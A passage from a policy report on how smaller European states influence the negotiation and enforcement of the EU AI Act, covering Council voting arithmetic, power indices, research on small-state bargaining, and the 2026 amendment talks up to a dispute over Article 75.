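# How Smaller European States Shape the Implementation and Enforcement of AI Rules

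## The rules, the institutions and the states

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states, so no national parliament has to pass its own version. Every government had a vote on the text, has one on any later change, and must set up national authorities to enforce part of the law.

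Most of these governments run small countries, and few of those countries have a company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of models that can do many different jobs. OpenAI and Google are American, and Mistral is French. Latvia has a vote on the rules for this industry although it has no such company of its own. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the rules on the models themselves, so Latvia mostly polices the products that companies build on top of them.

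A small state's vote and regulator may count for little without an AI industry behind them, but a government with no AI company to protect may also be freer to ask for strict rules. Which view is closer to the truth depends on details of law and staffing, which differ a good deal between channels of influence.

### Which states count as small

In this report, a smaller state is a European state with fewer people than the average EU member, which has about 16.7 million. That average is the Union's population of 452,162,974 divided by its 27 members. The population figure comes from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which gives the official populations for votes in 2026.

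Seven members are above it: Germany (83.5 million), France (68.6), Italy (59.6), Spain (49.1), Poland (37.5), Romania (19.0) and the Netherlands (18.2). Romania and the Netherlands are only just above it and much closer to Belgium than to Poland, so "mid-sized" describes them better than "large". The other twenty members are below it. Belgium has 11.9 million people, Czechia, Portugal, Sweden and Greece have between 10 and 11 million each, and Hungary and Austria have a little over 9 million each. Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Slovakia and Ireland have 5 to 6.5 million each, and Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia have 1.4 to 3.9 million. Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta have fewer than a million each. Together, the twenty have 116.6 million people, so about three quarters of the member states have about a quarter of the population.

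Five very large members pull the average population up, and the median member is Austria. If "small" meant below the median instead of below the average, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal, Sweden, Greece, Hungary and Austria would drop out. One practical advantage of using the average is that it falls in a wide gap between Belgium and the Netherlands, so no state is likely to cross it soon. Malta had the fastest population growth in the EU over the past year, at 24 per thousand, according to Thomas (2026), in *Where is the EU's population growing the most?*. Even at that rate, Belgium would need about 14 years to reach today's average.

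The smaller states also vary widely in size. Germany has seven times as many people as Belgium, but Belgium has almost 21 times as many as Malta, so Belgian and Maltese officials are unlikely to work under the same constraints. Population is also a poor guide to wealth. Luxembourg is one of the richest countries in the world per head, while Bulgaria, with more than nine times its population, is among the poorest in the EU. A small population doesn't rule out expertise either. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, has one of Europe's most developed systems of digital public services. Population figures can be used to work out a state's weight in a vote, but not whether its regulator employs anybody who knows how to test an AI model.

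The definition reaches beyond the EU, because Europe's AI rules do too. Three groups of states matter.

- **EU members** vote on the rules and enforce some of them.
- **The EEA EFTA states** are Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They take part in the EU's single market through an agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), under which they apply single-market law without voting on it. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), carries the label "Text with EEA relevance", which marks it as a candidate for inclusion in that agreement. All three countries are far below the population line.
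- **Candidate countries** are negotiating or preparing to join the EU and must bring their law into line with EU law before they do. Montenegro, Albania and Moldova are smaller states by any measure. Türkiye, with about as many people as Germany, is not.

Switzerland is a smaller state too, but it belongs to none of these groups.

### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and which authority a company deals with depends largely on which of the two it supplies. For example, a recruitment firm in Ljubljana might sell software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. It pays OpenAI for access to a language model and adds its own instructions, a list of vacancies and a screen that shows the ranking to a personnel manager. OpenAI supplies the model, and the firm supplies the system, which is the finished product with its particular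 purpose. The same model may also run inside a homework helper in Lisbon and a bank's customer chat in Vienna, each of which is a separate system.

The rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk and notes that most systems pose little or none.

The AI Act's strictest rules prohibit nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping internet or CCTV images to build face-recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a provider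 breaks this ban only if it intended the system for such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it.

High-risk systems are the next category below the banned uses, and a system can qualify in two ways. The first is through a use listed in the act, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or remote biometric identification. The Ljubljana firm's software is on that list. The second is under product safety law, when AI serves as a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety check, as some medical devices do. The amendment narrowed this second category to components that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a feature that only makes a machine more convenient does not qualify. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep a quality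 management system and put the product through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the act's requirements, before selling it.

Transparency duties cover more products than the rules for high-risk systems do, and they require less. According to the consultancy EY's summary, a company may have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or that AI generated what they are looking at. A chatbot on a shop's website can fall under these duties without being high-risk.

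A single AI model can have thousands of uses, so a list of uses would not help much in regulating models. The act therefore places duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, on the provider of any general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. Stricter rules apply to models "with systemic risk", which includes, for example, possible harm to democratic processes or to public and economic security. Marcelin writes that a model enters this category when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it, and that its provider must then evaluate the model and assess its risks. The version of the act that the EU adopted in 2024 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has reached that level.

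This legal category is the closest equivalent in EU law to "frontier model". However, a model can remain in the category long after newer ones have overtaken it, whereas "frontier" refers only to the best current models.

### The institutions

The **AI Office** is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

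The **AI Board** has one representative from each member state, so Malta has as many seats as Germany. It advises and coordinates but cannot impose fines. Its chair in November 2026 was Jean Carberry, whom *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions in its account of a meeting with the act's other advisory bodies (Uuk, 2026).

National **market surveillance authorities** check AI systems that are already on the market. They can demand documents, evaluate a system, order corrections or withdrawal, and impose fines. Every member state needs at least one, plus a notifying authority, which appoints the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale.

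In the example from Ljubljana, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's model and a Slovenian authority supervises the recruitment software. If OpenAI sold the recruitment software itself, the AI Office would supervise both, because the amendment makes the Office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

Two other institutions have easily confused names. The Council of the EU is where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, usually under a rule that counts both states and population. It adopted the AI Act and the 2026 amendment jointly with the European Parliament, and EU officials normally mean this body when they write "the Council". The Council of Europe is a separate organisation in Strasbourg, older than the EU and concerned mainly with human rights. Its more than forty member states include every EU member, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye.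 It has no part in the AI Act, but its members negotiated a separate treaty on AI, the Framework Convention.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The act takes effect in stages, and the amendment, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, changed the dates of several. The dates below come from the amended text and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

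| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
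| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the act's list, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that have their own safety law |

Under the original act, the rules for the listed high-risk uses would have started on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to check it. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on when standards and other tools were ready, but Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and the Parliament both rejected this and chose fixed dates.

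As a result, national enforcement is about sixteen months behind enforcement by Brussels, which already has its full powers over general-purpose models. National authorities can act on the prohibitions and many of the transparency duties, but the main rules for high-risk systems, which will be the bulk of their work, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Any judgement made in late 2026 about how well smaller states enforce the AI Act therefore rests more on their preparation than on cases.

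A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities that use it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

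## Voting power and what research finds about small-state influence

### How the Council counts votes

A Commission proposal for a law such as the AI Act passes the Council by qualified majority, which means that at least 55% of member states (currently 15 of 27) vote for it and that those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. About 80% of EU legislation passes this way, according to the Council of the EU's guide *Qualified majority*.

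Two voting rules matter to smaller states. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three governments alone cannot block a law, even if its supporters represent less than 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because a proposal needs fifteen governments to vote for it.

The five largest states, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have 298.3 million people, or 65.98% of the EU's population, according to the official figures that the Council of the EU uses for votes in 2026. Their share is about 65.8% in the newer Eurostat estimates that Thomas reports. On either figure, they meet the population condition on their own, but they need ten more governments to reach the required fifteen.

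The thirteen least populous states, Bulgaria and the twelve below it, together have 43.3 million people. That is 9.6% of the Union's population and fewer people than live in Spain. If all thirteen vote against a law or abstain, it fails because only fourteen governments are left to support it.

This veto is of limited use because it fails if any one of the thirteen states changes its position. Blocking by population takes fewer states, but at least one must be among the five largest, because the other 22 have only 34.0% of the population and a block needs more than 35%. Large states need partners too. Germany and France have 33.6%, and Bulgaria would take them just over 35%, but a block by population requires at least four states, so they would also need a fourth, even one as small as Malta.

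The smaller states cannot pass a law by themselves either. If Germany and Spain joined all 22 states outside the top five in supporting a text, the supporters would have 63.3% of the population, short of the required 65%. The law would still pass, because blocking it takes at least four states and only France, Italy and Poland would be left to oppose it. Such cases are very rare. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, cite an earlier count of 19 combinations of 24 states that fall short of 65%, out of about 134 million combinations of the 27 states.

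The voting rules therefore make smaller states better at blocking laws than at making them. This helps a government that wants to keep a burden off its companies more than one that wants to add a new duty to a draft law, unless the latter can credibly threaten to join a blocking minority over the rest of the law.

### What a vote is worth

A state's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. Between 1958 and 1973, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other states cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Because each of them had an even number of votes, this could never happen, so Luxembourg had no power over these decisions.

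Power indices measure how often a vote can make a difference. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, define the Banzhaf index in two steps. They take every possible coalition of states and call a state decisive if the result would change when that state switched sides. A state's Banzhaf power is then

ψ = (number of coalitions for which the state is decisive) / 2ⁿ

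where n is the number of states. The Banzhaf index is the state's ψ divided by the sum of ψ for all states, so that the 27 indices add up to 100%.

Malta's index of 1.74% means that Malta accounts for 1.74% of all cases in which some state is decisive, not that it would decide 1.74% of all votes.

Kovács and colleagues used 2023 populations to calculate both the index and a common alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index. If states join a coalition one at a time in random order, a state's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of possible orders in which its joining makes the coalition a winning one.

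| State | Share of EU population (%) | Banzhaf index (%) | Shapley–Shubik index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81 | 12.21 | 18.14 |
| Belgium | 2.62 | 3.08 | 2.62 |
| Ireland | 1.16 | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| Malta | 0.12 | 1.74 | 0.83 |

Germany has about 145 times as many people as Malta but only seven times as much voting power on the Banzhaf index and 22 times as much on the Shapley–Shubik index. Small states have more power than their populations would suggest on both indices, because one of the two conditions for a qualified majority in the Council of the EU counts every state equally. The size of this advantage depends on what one assumes about how states vote.

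The Banzhaf index assumes that each government votes independently and is as likely to vote yes as no, while the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that some proposals appeal to everybody and others to hardly anybody. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, think the second assumption is more realistic, since a bill that some governments like is more likely to attract others. If so, the seven-to-one ratio overstates Malta's relative voting power.

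A member's departure can reduce the voting power of some remaining states. Kirsch and colleagues found that when the United Kingdom left the EU, the large states gained power, with Poland's Banzhaf index rising by 29%, but the eight smallest lost it, with Malta's falling by 4%. Small states' votes were needed less often because the number of governments required for a majority had dropped from 16 to 15. If the threshold had stayed at 16, Malta's index would have risen by 24%.

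According to Kovács and colleagues, admitting six Western Balkan countries would instead increase the voting power of the least populous members. It would add only 3.9% to the EU's population but raise the required number of governments from 15 to 19. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia then joined, every current member would have less power than it has today.

Small states can also pool their votes. In the same study, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden would together have a higher Banzhaf index than Germany if they always voted as a bloc. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the bloc would rank below Germany, France and Italy. These states do not always vote together, and a power index cannot predict when they will.

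### Why votes predict little

Petróczy and Csató calculate that only 13.2% of possible coalitions can pass a law, so the Council would reject most proposals if governments voted at random. In practice it rarely rejects one, because negotiators usually keep working on a text until almost every government can accept it.

Most of this work happens well below ministerial level. After the Commission proposes a law, officials from the 27 governments go through it in a working group, often article by article. Their ambassadors or deputy ambassadors in Brussels then take up the unresolved issues in a committee called Coreper, and ministers deal with any that remain. Naurin and Lindahl (2007), in *Network Capital and Cooperation Patterns In the Working Groups of the Council*, reported that there were more than 150 of these preparatory bodies. They also found that ministers voted explicitly in only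 about 20% of cases, and that in many of those a single state was opposed.

The voting record therefore mainly shows which governments lost and wanted their opposition to be public. It omits the most effective opponents, because the chair won't put a text to a vote if, for example, two large states and a few small ones have enough votes to block it.

The voting rule still matters because negotiators know who could block a text and have little reason to make concessions to a government that could not. But the rule limits the bargaining without determining its result, so researchers who study influence have had to find other evidence.

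### Who works with whom

Since 2003, political scientists at the University of Gothenburg have surveyed national representatives in eleven Council committees and working groups every three years. They mainly ask which member states each representative most often cooperates with to develop a common position. The state named first gets ten points, the next gets nine, and so on. A state's total is its "network capital", a measure of how much others seek it out.

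Naurin and Lindahl analysed the first two rounds, which had 130 respondents in 2003 and 231 in 2006, with response rates above 80%. The United Kingdom, France and Germany took the top three places both times, but Sweden was fourth and Denmark sixth, ahead of Spain and Italy. Sweden's result may have been biased because Swedes had made the phone calls. In 2006 the researchers had a third of the interviews done from Florence, and Sweden did slightly better in those.

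The latest survey round, from 2021, had a response rate of 75%. *Cooperation in the Council of the EU* (Johansson, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Netherlands had taken the United Kingdom's place in the top three, followed by Sweden and Denmark. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all ranked above Spain, while Malta, Bulgaria and Croatia came last. Estonia ranked above Croatia although both are small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

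Johansson and colleagues ran a regression on 2,214 links between pairs of states from 2015 to 2021 and found that states with larger populations attracted more cooperation. But when the 2018 survey asked representatives what mattered in choosing a partner, 97% rated common interests as important, 45% personal relationships, and only 29% the size of the state. Representatives may have been reluctant to admit that size mattered, or large states may have a stake in more issues and so turn up more often as partners.

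Similar economic systems also strengthened cooperation, as did similar government ideology in recent years. Staying out of the euro did not weaken it, as Lindahl and Naurin had also found in an earlier survey of more than 600 representatives. But the models explained only 13 to 14% of the variation in cooperation between pairs of states.

Naurin and Lindahl also found signs that small states in particular benefit when their people generally trust each other. The Nordic countries are the usual examples of such trust, so its effect is hard to separate from that of geography. A country's standing also varied by subject. Portugal's score was more than four times as high in agriculture as in foreign and security policy, and Denmark's was more than twice as high in economic policy as in foreign and security policy. A government that others often consult about farm subsidies may therefore have little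 influence in negotiations about software.

Network capital gives a state only a chance to influence decisions. Other governments may seek out a state because it is well informed and pleasant to deal with, and still reject its position.

### Influence and luck

A second group of studies looks at results, mainly using a dataset called Decision-Making in the European Union (DEU). Its researchers ask negotiators and officials to identify the main disputes over a proposal and to place each government's initial position and the final outcome on a scale. The closer the outcome is to a government's position, the greater its "bargaining success". The first version of the dataset covered 70 proposals and 174 disputed issues from 1999 and 2000.

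Javier Arregui and Robert Thomson, in *States' bargaining success in the European Union* (2009), found only small differences between countries and no clear advantage for the large ones. Jonathan Golub disagreed in *How the European Union does not work* (2012), finding that the differences were substantial and that several small states did better than some of the largest.

These results are hard to reconcile with the surveys. If large states have more votes, more officials and more partners, they should win more often. One possible explanation is that large states ask for more. A large state has many industries and voters with opinions, so it may take a firm position far from those of other states. A small state with no strong interest in a dispute can take a position near the middle, where the outcome is likely to be.

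*Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), by the political theorist Brian Barry, distinguishes power, which changes the outcome, from luck, which is getting what you want without having to do anything. Suppose positions in a dispute range from 0, meaning no new duties for companies, to 100, meaning very strict ones. Twenty governments start between 40 and 50, a small state starts at 45 and a large one at 90. If the outcome is 50, the small state has the higher bargaining success, because the result is five points from its starting position and forty from the large state's. But the outcome might have been 45 without the large state and still 50 without the small one. In that case, only the large state had power over the outcome, and the small state's success was luck.

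Researchers can correct for some of this by comparing states that started equally far from the centre. One remaining difficulty, which Naurin and Lindahl point out, is that an initial position may be a bargaining offer rather than a sincere wish. A government that demands 90 in the hope of getting 60 will look unsuccessful when it gets 60.

The other difficulty is that the DEU data begin with the Commission's proposal. A small state that had persuaded the Commission to write the proposal its way would appear in the data to have merely happened to agree with it. Measures of bargaining success can therefore understate the influence of small states as well as exaggerate it.

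### Small administrations

Much of the research on small states examines how they cope with having few officials to send. Baldur Thorhallsson's *The Role of Small States in the European Union* (2000) drew on interviews with officials to compare how large and small members handled agricultural and regional policy. It found that small administrations were more informal and gave their negotiators more freedom. They concentrated on a few subjects of great national importance, worked closely with the Commission and did not pursue much of the rest. In a 2006 review of research on small states in the EU, Thorhallsson and Anders Wivel also treated such priority-setting as one of the main strategies available to these states.

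Diana Panke's *Small States in the European Union* (2010) used a survey and interviews to examine the 19 members that then had fewer Council votes than average. Panke found that small states differed widely in how actively they negotiated, and that newer members were generally less active. Perarnaud's *A step back to look ahead* (2021) reports that Panke, in a 2012 article on lobbying, counted Sweden, Finland and Czechia among the states with the strongest links to the Commission and the European Parliament, along with France and the Netherlands.

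A small staff is a handicap, but governments can make it better or worse. In *Dr. Trisha Meyer in conversation with Clément Perarnaud*, Perarnaud explained that some governments can form a position early and update it as talks go on, while others have slow procedures and few resources. Large countries can be slow too: Germany took two years to settle its position on the most disputed article of the EU's copyright directive because its ministries wanted different things.

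A weakness of the research on priority-setting is that a government's priorities are easiest to identify after a negotiation. If Estonia does well on data policy, researchers may infer from that success that data policy was its priority. A fair test would need a list of the government's priorities made before the negotiation starts.

### Three digital laws

Perarnaud's study is the most useful for technology policy because it follows specific coalitions through individual laws. It uses the third version of the DEU dataset, which covers 16 negotiations and is based on 145 interviews from 2016 to 2020. Perarnaud looked closely at three digital laws, on the free flow of non-personal data, electronic communications and copyright.

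Smaller states did well on the free flow of data. They wanted to stop governments from requiring companies to store data within their borders. In December 2016, sixteen heads of state or government, thirteen of them from smaller states, asked for action in a letter to the president of the European Council. France and Germany opposed the idea at first, and France persuaded the Commission to delay the proposal. After it appeared in September 2017, the dispute moved to exceptions. France and Germany wanted several, including ones for public data and national security.

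The supporters worked through the "digital like-minded group", an informal alliance of negotiators that Danish and Estonian officials in Brussels had started in 2015. Its members met regularly, compared draft compromises and divided up the lobbying. Perarnaud credits this coordination with containing France's objections and breaking up a blocking minority. Spain's gradual change of position was also essential.

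This is better evidence of influence than a success score because it shows a sequence of events: a blocking minority existed, the group tried to break it up, and it then dissolved. But it does not show what small states could have done alone, because the United Kingdom, Poland and the Netherlands were among the group's most active members, the technology industry was on the same side, and the Commission's proposal was already close to what the group wanted.

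On the copyright directive, by contrast, members of the group disagreed with each other, so they could not use the group at all. Finland, the Netherlands and Poland led the opposition to a new right for press publishers to charge internet platforms for using their articles. France and Germany wanted that right, and the final directive created it.

Even when like-minded states agreed, a shortage of votes limited their influence. In 2016 Sweden launched the D9, a ministerial group of nine countries chosen for their digital progress. Some negotiators complained that nine states had too few votes to influence a law, while Poland and Czechia resented being left out. A year later both countries had joined, and the group became the D9+.

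### The presidency

Estonia also held the Council presidency when the Commission published the data proposal. Every member state, whatever its size, takes a six-month turn in this role, during which its officials chair most meetings, plan the agenda and draft compromises. The evidence is mixed on whether the presidency gives a country as small as Estonia more influence.

Jonas Tallberg, in *The agenda-shaping powers of the EU Council Presidency* (2003), argued that a chair can put new issues on the agenda, give some issues more attention than others, and keep some off the agenda. Using DEU data, Robert Thomson found in *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (2008) that outcomes were closer to a state's position when it held the presidency at the time of the final decision. A state that opens a negotiation but hands it on to the next chair may therefore gain very little from the presidency.

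Johansson and colleagues expected a presidency to bring a state more partners as well, during its term or afterwards, but found no such gain. States in the same group of three consecutive presidencies even cooperated less than other pairs. The surveys took place during the presidencies of Luxembourg, Bulgaria and Slovenia, all smaller states, so the result is relevant here, but three presidencies are a small sample. This does not contradict Thomson, because the chair may still write the final compromise. Other governments expect it to be neutral, so they would be unlikely to name it as an ally in developing a common position.

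A small state can also seem influential by luck, when the outcome would have been much the same without it. In the first half of 2026, Cyprus, one of the EU's smallest members, chaired the Council's talks on a Commission proposal to revise the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* describes a compromise text that removed all the substance of the proposal. Any chair might have produced much the same text, because the other governments were already reluctant to reopen the law and Cyprus was trying to reassure the most worried of them.

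### Conditions for influence

The studies support five conditions under which smaller states should have more influence. Each can be tested on a new law, as long as one first records the positions the Commission and the majority held before the state acted.

1. **A possible block.** Smaller states should win more concessions when their side includes thirteen governments, or at least four with more than 35% of the population. If much weaker groups do just as well, voting power matters less than the arithmetic suggests.
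2. **An early start.** A proposal from a smaller state should have a better chance if it circulates before France and Germany have settled their positions. The dates of position papers would show whether this is so.
3. **Agreement within the group.** Standing alliances such as the D9+ should help on issues where their members already want roughly the same thing, and make little difference elsewhere.
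4. **Few priorities.** A small administration should move the text further on the two or three points it ranked highest in advance than on the rest of the same law. Comparing a state with itself also avoids the problem that Denmark and Bulgaria differ in a hundred other ways.
5. **The chair at the end.** A presidency should help most in the last months of a negotiation, and only where more than one version of the text could win a majority. The final version should then be closer to the chair's own position than the draft it inherited.

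## How smaller states bargained over the AI Act in the Council

Governments in the Council negotiated the original AI Act from 2021 to 2024 and its amendment from November 2025 to June 2026. Smaller states chaired large parts of both negotiations. The second is much easier to study because 21 governments' written comments on one of the drafts have become public.

### The first negotiation, 2021 to 2024

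The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Slovenia took over the Council presidency that July and circulated a first, partial compromise in November. The compromise added an article on AI systems with no particular purpose, which the Commission had left out. Under Slovenia's version, the provider of such a system would have had no duties merely for putting it on the market. France, which held the presidency next, wanted these providers to have duties. Czechia then brought the governments to a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Czech text included duties for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, but left the Commission to work out later how those duties would apply.

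The final law took little from either version. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for rules on "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose AI models, and its talks with the Council nearly failed over them. That November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on these models and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a company developing such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The three states had about 47% of the EU's population, far more than they needed to block the law in the Council, but they also needed a fourth government to join them.

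No smaller state joined them. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. In February 2024, while Belgium held the Council presidency, the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text.

This was at most a partial victory for the smaller states. The Parliament had refused to give up binding rules, and Spain, which chaired the December talks, had already proposed stricter duties for only the most capable models. Germany announced its support a few days before the ambassadors met, which left France and Italy with about 28% of the EU's population and little hope of blocking the law. The result depended on the smaller states refusing to help block it, but they may have refused because they wanted an AI law more than they cared about this part of it.

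### The D9+

The D9+, a ministerial group that Sweden launched in 2016, is the obvious place to look for joint action by smaller states on AI. Its thirteen members, ten of them smaller states, are Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden.

On paper, the group's thirteen governments can block a law by number alone. They could also block by population, since their countries have about 170 million people, or 38% of the Union. The group could still block by population if Luxembourg left, but it could not block at all if either Spain or Poland left.

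In October 2020, before the Commission had proposed a law on AI, all the group's members except Slovenia signed a joint position paper led by Denmark. France and Latvia signed it too. The fourteen governments wanted to rely on voluntary measures where possible and to treat only a few uses of AI as high-risk. The Commission proposed a binding law instead. It did limit the high-risk category, but it had already suggested in a white paper that February that it would mainly regulate high-risk uses. The governments' success on this point looks more like what Brian Barry calls luck, getting a desired outcome without having to bring it about, than like power.

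The group's ministers have since called for simpler digital rules, which the 2026 amendment is meant to provide. However, it was in October 2024 that the leaders of all 27 states made the call that led to the amendment, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The group's members also disagreed about one of the amendment's main changes, the transfer of supervision to Brussels. Ireland, Estonia, Poland and the Netherlands objected to it, Sweden supported several of the new provisions, and Spain did not object to the central one.

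### From proposal to law in seven months

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, six weeks before Denmark's presidency ended. That left time for little more than questions, which Commission officials answered on 15 December in the Antici Group (Simplification), the committee of national officials that handled the proposal.

Any advantage from starting early went in this case to Germany, the largest state, which sent in a position paper on 23 October, almost four weeks before the proposal. In late February, Estonia told the other governments that it was still working on its negotiating mandate and that its comments were subject to scrutiny by its parliament.

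Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January 2026 with a hard deadline of 2 August, when the original high-risk rules would otherwise start to apply. It hoped for a negotiating mandate by March or April, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*, and got one on 13 March.

The Council reached this point in three rounds. In each, the presidency wrote a compromise text and officials discussed it. After the first two, governments also sent comments in a table that set their proposed wording and reasons beside the draft. The presidency then decided, without a vote, which suggestions to accept and wrote the next version. The comments on the first version ran to 226 pages, and Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described them as a sign that governments increasingly wanted to regain control over sensitive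 parts of the text.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains comments from the five largest states, the Netherlands and fifteen of the twenty smaller states. It has none from Bulgaria, Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania or Cyprus, which held the Council presidency. Malta sent some of the most carefully argued comments, although it had come last, along with Bulgaria and Croatia, in the Gothenburg survey of who works with whom.

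On 13 March the ambassadors in Coreper agreed on the mandate, the position the presidency defends in talks with the Parliament. The Parliament confirmed its own position on 25 March. The next day negotiators from the Council, the Parliament and the Commission held the first trilogue, a closed meeting of the three institutions. Officials then worked through a four-column table of the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's version, the Council's version and a draft agreement. By 17 April they had settled most rows, and Cyprus went back to the ambassadors with five open questions.

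Cyprus's presidency is a good example of what a chair can do. The Parliament wanted to take AI in medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and other products with their own safety laws largely out of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Member governments had told Cyprus that they did not support this, so it drafted a package of smaller concessions in four variants. Only the last would have moved any product laws out, and it gave machinery as an example. Machinery is the only sector moved in the adopted text, so the outcome was among the options Cyprus had drafted. But Cyprus has hardly any machinery industry, so there is no sign that it was using the chair for its own benefit.

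Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May and ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, the day before Cyprus's Council presidency ended.

When Ireland took the chair of the Council on 1 July, the text was finished, and only the signing on 8 July and publication later that month remained. Ireland had been one of the sharpest critics of the new rules on supervision, and if the talks had lasted a few more weeks, Irish officials would have drafted the compromises on those rules. The August deadline made such a delay unlikely, and governments had already made clear at a meeting of ambassadors on 25 February that they wanted a quick deal.

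The deadline also gave governments a reason not to hold out over a single article. The Council votes on the whole text, so a government that blocked it over supervision would also have blocked the delay to the high-risk rules.

### The dispute over Article 75

Article 75 of the AI Act determines who supervises an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app are such systems, so the article covers much of the AI that Europeans use directly. The 2024 version gave the AI Office powers over these systems, but not exclusive ones.

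The Commission proposed to make them exclusive. It also wanted the AI Office to supervise any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category in EU law that starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The only exception was for AI in products with their own EU safety laws. National authorities would have had to cooperate, and the Commission would have defined the AI Office's enforcement powers itself in a later act.

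Cyprus's first compromise changed two of these points. As the presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note* (2026), it made critical infrastructure a second exception and moved the AI Office's main powers into the law itself. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) followed on 12 February. It limited how the AI Office could act but extended the Office's reach, although Agence Europe's headline, *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, mentions only the limits. The Office would now also supervise a system whose provider belonged to the same "undertaking" as the model's provider, so a company could not avoid this supervision by putting its model and its app into separate subsidiaries.

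This second version is the one on which the 21 governments commented.

**Ireland** objected most broadly. It urged the others to wait until they knew whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had succeeded. It also complained that Cyprus had not dealt with its earlier comments. Ireland argued that the drafts would "undermine the country-of-origin principle", under which the authorities of the state where a company has its EU base supervise it for the whole Union. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so this principle makes Irish regulators important well beyond Ireland. For very large platforms, Ireland proposed that the AI Office act only if the home authority had not acted on the same infringement.

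Austria recorded its "strong opposition" to letting Article 75 override nationally defined supervision. It wanted national authorities to keep supervising AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes, along with all the prohibited practices. It also argued that a high-risk system needs a specific intended purpose, because otherwise nobody can test whether it is fit for that purpose, while a general-purpose system by definition has many purposes. Austria concluded that no system could be both, and that the original act had therefore never put any high-risk system under the AI Office.

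This argument's weak point is that Article 75 covers any system "based on" a general-purpose model, including one with a narrow purpose, such as a recruitment tool that OpenAI might offer. Austria could at least point to the article's original heading, which referred to general-purpose AI systems, but the amendment removed those words.

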